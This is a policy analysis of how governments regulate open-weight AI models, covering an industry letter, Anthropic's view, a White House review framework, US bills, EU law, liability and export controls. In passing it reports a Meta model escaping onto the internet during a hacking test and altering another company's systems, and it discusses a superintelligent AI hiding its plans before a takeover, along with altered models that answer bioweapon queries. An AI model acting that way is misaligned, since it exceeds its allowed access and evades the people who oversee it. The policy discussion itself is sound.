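The signatories' claims about security are more contentious. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside teams will find more faults than one company can. They compare this to open-source software, which most of the internet relies on.

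The comparison has limits, because a programmer can read source code to see what it does, but nobody can read a file of weights that way.

The signatories also warn that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". This is a good argument about providers raising their prices or cutting off customers, but it is weaker about hidden faults, because thousands of firms that download the same open model also share its faults.

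The letter asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which in practice means acting only after someone has been hurt. It discusses hacking but not fraud or biological weapons. CyberScoop reports that security experts warn that low-level criminals, who used to lack the skill or resources for serious attacks, would be among the biggest beneficiaries. The experts and the signatories could both be right, since a cheap and capable model helps anyone who can't afford skilled staff.

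Commercial interests explain many of the signatures. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips. Fireworks and DigitalOcean, which make money when people run open-weight models on their machines, also signed. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, but signing committed it to little, because the letter doesn't require anyone to release a model or rule out testing before release. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks signed too, which is some evidence that security professionals see a benefit in open weights, although more attacks would also bring these companies more customers.

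### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement three days after the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He also worries about misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, where he thinks open weights may be riskier because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using such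 models would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to misuse them.

The BOSSAI case supports him on that point. A rule for American businesses would not have stopped a man in Taiwan who ran altered models himself. A broader ban that also covered download sites and cloud companies might have made his work harder.

Amodei instead wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He accepts that testing would only work if it were global, including the Chinese government. He thinks such cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, which threaten China too.

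His main disagreement with the letter is over defence. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' argument about defenders concerns hacking, where a defender can patch a flaw in days. Each side may be right about its own example, but neither offers evidence about fraud.

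The statement leaves out what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. The rule would amount to a ban on that model if the government could stop the release, but otherwise the test would only warn people about a model they could then download. The omission matters because Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking abilities are close to those of a model Anthropic restricts, would be a strong candidate for failing. Anthropic and the signatories therefore disagree more than their shared praise for open weights suggests.

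Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models and a failed test would keep a cheaper competitor off the market. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers the company's concerns about hacking credible. It adds that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

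### What the White House exempted

On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told officials to design a review of advanced models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence or advance approval for a model. On 4 August, officials described the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies.

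The government does not plan to publish the framework, so the public knows it only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers can voluntarily submit such a model up to 30 days before release. During that time, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it, and limits access even for the developer's own staff. Open models are exempt, and under one clause the framework cannot be read as restricting them after release.

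Reports differ on whose open models are exempt. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) says the exemption covers open models made by American companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, say the same. Axios mentions no such limit, and neither does Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

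Under either version, no open-weight developer has to submit a model, wherever it is based. Ramkumar also reports that the framework asks only the makers of closed American models to submit anything, which leaves out every Chinese model, open or closed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, and Chinese developers have less reason to seek it. The text is unpublished, so it is unclear whether the exemption itself mentions nationality.

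Chinese models fall outside the framework but could still face other restrictions, which Hoefer described as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. Officials had earlier considered options including putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, officially discouraging the use of their models, and letting American companies host those models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. The last option would give hosts a reason to watch for misuse, but it would not affect someone who runs a model privately.

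The Decoder reports that the administration backed off from bans for now after the industry objected. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as supporting open development while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology. This position lets officials act against one Chinese company without restricting open weights in general.

For preventing misuse, the exemption seems to exempt the wrong models, since review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw. The best defence of the exemption is that tests of closed models give early warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. That argument was more convincing in August, when Kimi K3 was well behind, than after Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5. Tests of closed models also can't show how easily people can remove the safeguards from a particular open model.

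TechCentral.ie suggests that the exemption was meant to help America compete with China, but critics told Axios that it might do the opposite. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, said it could help Chinese open-model companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

Some companies exempt from the White House framework expect an advantage from facing fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Officials had left most of these companies out of the discussions. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework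 is an incumbent advantage*. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models, and Xinhua's report suggests that a jump in ability could trigger this. The administration had not announced the change by early December, but on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that companies in every sector benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

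### The case for testing open models too

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the signatories that banning open models as a category would be "a terrible idea". But in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that they should not be exempt from safety rules, because publishing the weights is a business decision and doesn't make a model safer.

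His best example is Meta. During a hacking test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework, a closed Muse Spark could qualify for review, but the more capable open version would not, even though nobody could withdraw it after its release.

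One objection MacCarthy considers is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them within minutes. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. This reply is weak because the company hosting a closed model can notice and step in. A better reply is that reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

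Another objection is that a ban on models that fail would stop only honest users. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* makes the same point about Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still get them. Most people download weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the models on a large cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. A ban would push dangerous models into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary users don't go.

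He is probably right about very large models, which need a server costing tens of thousands of dollars a month. Even an imperfect ban could reduce harm. In the free-entry model, forcing fraudsters onto hidden servers at twice the price would halve the total stolen. In practice the drop would be smaller, because many fraudsters would switch to a slightly weaker model that is still legal. A ban would do much less about models that fit on a laptop, since no cloud company would be there to enforce it.

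Foreign servers and customers would remain out of reach, so MacCarthy wants cooperation with China. He would let models into the American market only if they pass safety tests, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same condition. This condition would put pressure on a company that wants American customers, but not on one that publishes its weights for prestige or at its government's request.

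### The case for safer American models

Hedlin shares MacCarthy's concern about safety but would respond by building more open-weight models. He argues that if America stopped building them, people everywhere would still download Chinese models, and American researchers would have less influence over how safe those are. He wants America to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove and to share them with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

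He also thinks American open models would make an agreement easier to reach, because both countries would then give something up by accepting common rules. If only China published advanced models, American proposals would look like an attempt to hold back China's industry.

To pay for this, Hedlin suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Agencies would also prefer such models where they need to adapt a model or run it themselves. Closed labs could sell other American developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

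The plan would help businesses that want a cheap model they can trust, and it might reduce accidental harm by careless owners. Its effect on deliberate misuse is doubtful. A fraudster picks the most useful model available, so a safer American model won't protect anyone from him if a comparable Chinese model has weaker safeguards. The plan also calls for durable safeguards that don't exist yet. Paying for them could speed up the research if the government tests their durability before it pays.

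### Whether governments can wait for visible harm

By preferring "demonstrated harms", the signatories are betting that governments can act after the first damage. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of that bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, although he expects open weights to prove unsustainable. He is advising people who worry about AI risk and have limited political influence to use.

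Alexander argues that the public resents preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly, even excessively, after a small one. He concludes that campaigning for early action is worthwhile only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks this applies to a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready, but not to criminal hacking, because the damage would become visible while it was still bearable. After some billions of dollars in losses, he predicts, "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He argues that fighting the companies behind the letter before then would use up influence and fail, and that the companies might turn out to be right.

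This argument is most persuasive for large attacks on companies, which are hard to hide. It is less persuasive for the small frauds that account for much of the fear about mass misuse. Banks and police would probably record these as ordinary scams, and the public may get used to more of them without ever panicking. Heavy losses from internet crime have not led to a ban on the tools that criminals use, and Alexander himself remarks that hundreds of people get hacked every day.

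A late reaction would also leave every published model in circulation. Moonshot set 27 July as the date for publishing Kimi K3's weights and published K3.1 Pro's 100 days later. At that pace, people would already have downloaded three newer models by the time a government that took a year to respond had acted. How much this matters depends on the harm. Old models become less useful for hacking as people patch the flaws those models can exploit. Banks can block familiar scams but can't make lonely people less trusting, and instructions for making a virus don't go out of date.

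An American ban also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. They could keep releasing new ones, and Americans could still download them from foreign sites. Alexander's prediction that the government will "ban everything" is therefore more plausible than the assumption that the ban would end the danger. The ban might do so if China reacted to the same disaster, but China wouldn't necessarily share Washington's alarm.

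Waiting is hardest to justify for terrorism. Alexander points out that in a list of biological attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one and set off the panic in time.

However, a median doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. If nine attacks kill nobody and a tenth kills 5,000 people, the median is still zero. Two of Alexander's own examples of disasters that provoked a strong reaction are the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID, and neither was a small warning. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people, but the government responded far less strongly than it did in 2001.

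Alexander concedes what he calls the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only a little help. The size of this problem depends on two numbers. If attempts happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, and the stage of modest help lasts t years, then

$$\text{chance of no early warning} = e^{-rt}$$

If terrorists make one attempt every two years and the stage lasts one year, the chance of no warning is about 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and at two attempts a year the chance would fall to 14%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much his argument depends on terrorists trying often and failing first. Investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped, which is harder when the model ran on the attacker's own computer. Alexander's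 fallback is that hacking alone will alarm people enough. That is possible, but governments would have to respond to stolen data with rules that also cover biology.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, takes the opposite approach and examines in advance how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack using hacking, biology or chemistry. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen and describes two hypothetical scenarios. Because no such attack has occurred, nobody can yet use the predictions to show that waiting is unsafe, but people could correct such mistakes before an attack.

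Some precautions also take much less political influence than the ban Alexander advises against fighting for. He accepts policies that are worthwhile for other reasons even if they incidentally hurt open weights, and testing before release could be one of them. Amodei thinks there is almost a consensus for such testing. If a first attack came, a government that had tested open-weight models would at least know which published models could have helped the attackers and which new releases to stop first.

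## Laws and bills on the release of model weights

American policy on open weights still largely follows July 2024 advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting publication, and recommended that the government monitor the risks, test models and prepare to act if the evidence changed. Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, and members of Congress have drafted several bills that go beyond monitoring. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before a new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

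### Power to block a release

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government stop the release of a model it considered unsafe. Rozen (2026) reported the talks for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and Stan (2026) summarised the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

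Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said the talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, so the pact was probably never meant to cover ordinary fraud. No text was public by 14 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

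The SAFE AI Act is a different bill, from the House of Representatives. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026) records the release of a full draft on 2 December. The outline's announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes duties to adopt a safety framework and report incidents, civil penalties for violations, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules, which the senators' draft would prevent. (A Senate bill from July has the same short name. AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*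 (2026) gives its purpose as prohibiting certain AI models across the federal government.)

In November, Jacobs and the other sponsors described a bill about "frontier" AI and did not mention open weights. Coverage under the senators' draft also depended on how advanced a model is. On those terms, either bill would cover a sufficiently capable open-weight model unless it included an exemption like the one in the White House's voluntary review.

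Critics of such bills complain that they would license publication. A licence makes it illegal to publish a model until an official approves, while a blocking power leaves publication legal until an official objects. The senators' draft gave officials a blocking power, so the critics are wrong to call it a licence. The difference matters a lot for a hosted model, because the government can still step in after release. With an open-weight model, an objection after publication comes too late. Officials would have to examine every advanced open-weight model beforehand, and developers would have to wait for them, so the critics are mostly right about how the draft would have to work for open weights. Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

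The emergency authority in the SAFE AI Act has the same problem, because an order to American download sites and cloud companies couldn't reach private copies or foreign sites.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes much closer to a true licence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains that the bill would keep an advanced system out of interstate and foreign commerce until it met safety criteria. The Department of Energy would examine the training data and weights and run the tests, including simulated attacks and evaluations by outsiders. The official text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), states that the purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later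 regulation. So the bill would stop releases now to find out what rules are needed, which is nearly the reverse of the advice from 2024.

### Who has to persuade a court

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government would have to go to court and show an imminent catastrophic risk to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says this would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

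If an American company had followed Kimi K3's schedule, government lawyers would have had only four days between the evaluators' report and the planned release to prove from the report's technical findings that a catastrophe was imminent.

Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They had earlier written a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that Obernolte wanted a bill that would override state AI laws and spent months looking for a Democrat to support one. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to join. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Obernolte's office, defines the term "independent verification organization", an outside body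 to check developers' work.

The same list includes "material modification". A definition of that term could matter a great deal for open weights if a law uses it to determine when the original developer stops being responsible for an altered model. But a law could also use it only to determine when a developer's own update needs a new review.

### Who pays for an altered copy

Critics also fear that developers will be held responsible for what others do to their models. This fear had some basis in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, a fine-tuned copy would have counted as a version of the developer's model unless the person who altered it used a very large amount of computing power, costing over $10 million. Removing a model's refusals can cost tens of dollars, so nearly every copy altered this way would still have counted as the developer's.

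The reported terms of the Senate draft are milder. They would require a developer to take reasonable steps and show proof to the commerce secretary, rather than pay for every harm that follows. The civil penalties in the SAFE AI Act are likewise for violating the bill's own rules. Still, a developer who publishes weights knows that people will remove the model's refusals, so reasonable steps under the Senate draft would presumably include testing a version without them. OpenAI could have offered its test of gpt-oss as proof.

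The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a stricter approach. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that would "impose strict liability on frontier AI developers for catastrophic harms". Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm even if it was careful. The bill treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category in which American courts have long included blasting with explosives. The stated reason is that the harm could be too large for any victim or downstream company to absorb or insure. The bill has no legal force unless a state adopts it.

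The argument for strict liability is that the developer decides whether to publish and should take the harm into account. But a developer that publishes open weights receives very little of the benefit. Suppose a published model saves its users $50 million a year, earns its developer $5 million from hosting, and causes $10 million of harm through altered copies. The public gains from the release, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $5 million, so it would keep the model closed. If the harm were $80 million, keeping the model closed would be the right decision, but a developer without liability would still publish it. Strict liability would keep the model closed in both cases.

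A victim can already sue a developer for negligence under American law. Courts often hold that a careless company is not liable for harm caused by a criminal's act, unless the company could have foreseen that act. Thousands of altered models are in circulation, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone removing its model's refusals. It is harder for the victim to prove which model the criminal used. Even professional investigators could not identify the model in most of the criminal cases from 2026.

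The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control becomes liable for the modified product. For an abliterated model, that might be an anonymous uploader. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside a business. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not money lost to a scam.

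### Duties already in force

The European Union's AI Act is the main law in force with specific rules for open models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, to have a copyright policy, and to publish a summary of their training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from writing the documentation if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Some restrictive licences, including several of Meta's, would not meet these conditions.

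The exemption therefore saves open-source developers some paperwork, and it ends where the dangers begin. The article continues: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." Developers of those models have to test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the computing for a model's main training run is

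$$\text{calculations} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so it crosses the threshold if its training used more than

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens}$$

or 16 trillion. Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, a much smaller model from 2025, and K3.1 Pro also had extensive post-training. It very probably counts as a model with systemic risk. A model with 5 billion active parameters and the same amount of training data would use about a twentieth of the threshold and would normally keep the exemption, although the European Commission can designate a model below the line. Someone who only wants to send convincing letters from a bank may need nothing larger.

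The duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer can do this with a model it hosts, but it can't recall copies of published weights that others have downloaded.

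People who alter a model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This threshold spares a hospital that adapts a model to its own records from the duties of an AI company. Abliteration also falls far below the threshold, so nobody takes on new duties when a stranger uploads a version that never refuses.

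California's narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report critical incidents. It has no exemption for open weights, but its threshold is 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times the European one. By the same estimate, K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, so it may well fall short.

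China's government has the most direct power over the companies that publish most of the strongest models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public in China, some of which need a security assessment and registration with the regulator. The rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and they do little to govern what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

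### Paying or helping developers to publish

Other proposals treat the shortage of American open-weight models as the problem. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), a think-tank brief, proposes a safe harbor from antitrust law for labs that agree to publish capable open-weight models "on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations". Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and the leading labs have already asked Congress for a safe harbor so that they can work together against security threats such as theft and distillation of their models.

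This scheme ties publication to a test, so a lab could miss its release date if its model failed. Moonshot, by contrast, promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by a fixed date. The scheme's usefulness depends on what the evaluators test, because they will learn little about the copies that criminals use if they examine the model only as released.

The safe harbor wouldn't protect a lab from lawsuits over misuse, which might worry it more than antitrust law does. Congress could offer that protection as well, for example to a developer that tested an altered version, published the results and stayed below a fixed limit. That would give developers a reason to repeat OpenAI's test, but it would also leave victims with nobody to sue if the test had missed something.

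The brief lists low prices as a benefit of open weights, since competition between hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. In the free-entry model, lower prices also increase the total that fraudsters steal. But American releases would probably add little harm, because Chinese models already compete in this way.

Congress has also considered promoting open models without requiring a test. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation, which was advancing in early September, to encourage the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Publicising those risks could help a business choose a supplier, but it would not discourage a fraudster, who would prefer a model with weaker safeguards. According to the Manhattan Institute's brief, independent testing found Chinese models far easier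 to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones.

### Releasing a model by degrees

All these proposals treat publication as a single event. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, in which a developer may open a model further as the developer shows that it is safe. A developer might begin with hosted access, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if the evidence supported doing so. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed a similar order. No law requires these stages, so a developer can publish the weights without going through the earlier ones.

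The hosted stage is useful only if it lasts long enough for problems to appear. Suppose a serious fault takes 30 days of wide use to come to light on average, with an equal chance of discovery each day. The chance of finding it during a stage of d days is then

$$1 - e^{-d/30}$$

The twelve days between the hosted launch of K3.1 Pro and the publication of its weights would give a 33% chance, and 90 days would give a 95% chance. With a 90-day wait, a hospital that can't send patient notes to an outside host goes without the model for three months, and a rival may publish first.

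Users of a hosted model can't edit its weights, however, so even a long trial won't reveal how the model behaves once somebody has removed its refusals. The developer has to test that separately. Monitoring also won't reveal much fraud if fraudsters know the weights are coming and wait for them.

A legislature could require developers to host the most capable models for a minimum period before releasing the weights, without giving any official the power to refuse the release. This would be a much weaker measure than a licence, but it would give evaluators time to finish their work, which they did not have with K3.1 Pro.

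### What export controls can reach

The American government has already used export controls on closed AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

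Letting someone use a hosted model may not count as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. But the order was effective, and it harmed lawful users considerably. An American accountant with no foreign connections lost access along with everyone else.

The same order would have failed against an open-weight model, because a criminal needs only one copy. At the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, they would have downloaded it roughly 100,000 times if the Commerce Department had taken a single day to react, though many of those downloads would have been repeats.

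American export rules generally exclude technology and software that are already freely available to the public. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the controls did not cover published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The government could control weights that an American developer has not yet published, though it would have to narrow the exclusion for public material. It could also limit sales of advanced chips. A Chinese developer needs a great many of them to train its next model, so the limits could delay that model for honest and dishonest users alike.

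Chips are also a chokepoint for running the largest models, but a criminal can rent them from cloud companies in many countries instead of importing them. A government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, which would help investigators even if it blocked few people. A model small enough to run on a gaming computer has no chokepoint left once its weights are public.

### Whether weights are speech

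An American law that required permission to publish weights would probably be challenged in court. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems prudent, because if Congress left them out and a court ruled that weights are speech, the court could strike the scheme down when the government needed it.

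The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court found that source code was speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

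Both cases concerned code that a person can read. Operators download the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model to get work done, not to read the company's views, which makes weights look more like a machine than a book. But researchers also publish weights to share their findings, and others study them to learn how a model works. A court might accept that publishing weights is partly expressive and still allow the government to regulate what the weights can do, as courts have done with some other software.

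If weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to release them would need strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor must prove its case, and that the court must rule promptly. For weights, that might mean a 30-day limit, after which the developer could publish unless the government had sued. The law would also need a clear standard, such as a measured level of hacking ability, because a vague word like "unsafe" would let officials block a model whose political answers they disliked.

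These protections conflict with the needs of safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute published its results for K3.1 Pro 46 days after the hosted launch. A 30-day limit might have expired before American officials had comparable evidence. They could have tested faster with early access, but the law would have to require developers to provide it.

The senators' draft would leave a blocked company to challenge the decision, while Anthropic's would make the government go to court. This provision of Anthropic's draft, which Hashim and other safety advocates criticise, is more likely to satisfy *Freedman*. The senators' version might survive too, because the Supreme Court has since relaxed the *Freedman* requirement for some licences that don't involve judging the content of speech.

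A foreign developer publishing from abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download its model might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. If weights are speech, a ban on downloading Chinese models would face a similar objection.

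### One case under each instrument

Suppose an anonymous person downloads an altered copy of a Chinese model, runs it on a rented server and tells it to make money and not get caught. The agent poses as a bank and takes $400 from each of several hundred people. Fraud is already illegal, so a new law helps only if it makes one of the steps harder: publishing the model, altering it, obtaining a copy, running it or keeping the money. The last two columns of the table are judgments about this case, and they might be different if the user were a terrorist or a large company.

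| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Step it affects | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft with a blocking power | talks stalled in September; no text public by mid-September | none abroad; could stop an American developer from publishing a similar model | delay, and the loss of any blocked model |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | obtaining or running a copy, if an emergency order bound American sites and cloud companies; small frauds would hardly trigger one | sudden loss of a model they rely on |
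| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | introduced in September 2025 | perhaps obtaining a copy from an American site | long waits for new models; some never arrive |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | model bill for states | none; the harm is not catastrophic | fewer open-weight models |
| EU Product Liability Directive | applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | none; money lost to scams is outside it | some added cost for commercial software |
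| EU AI Act | in force | publishing, if the model is large enough; a smaller one escapes most safety duties | little for users of small models; some developers may avoid Europe |
| California transparency law | took effect in January 2026 | none; the model is probably below the threshold | very little |
| Antitrust safe harbor | think-tank proposal | none; the person already has a model | less competition between labs, if they abuse the protection |
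| Promotion of American open models | advancing in Congress in September | none | public money, and little else |
| Graduated release | voluntary | publishing, which it delays; the person can wait or use an older model | weeks or months without private use |
| Export controls on chips | already in use against China | training of later models; little effect on running this one | dearer or scarcer computing in the countries affected |
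| Export controls on weights | published material generally excluded | none once the weights are public | severe for a hosted model, as in June 2026 |
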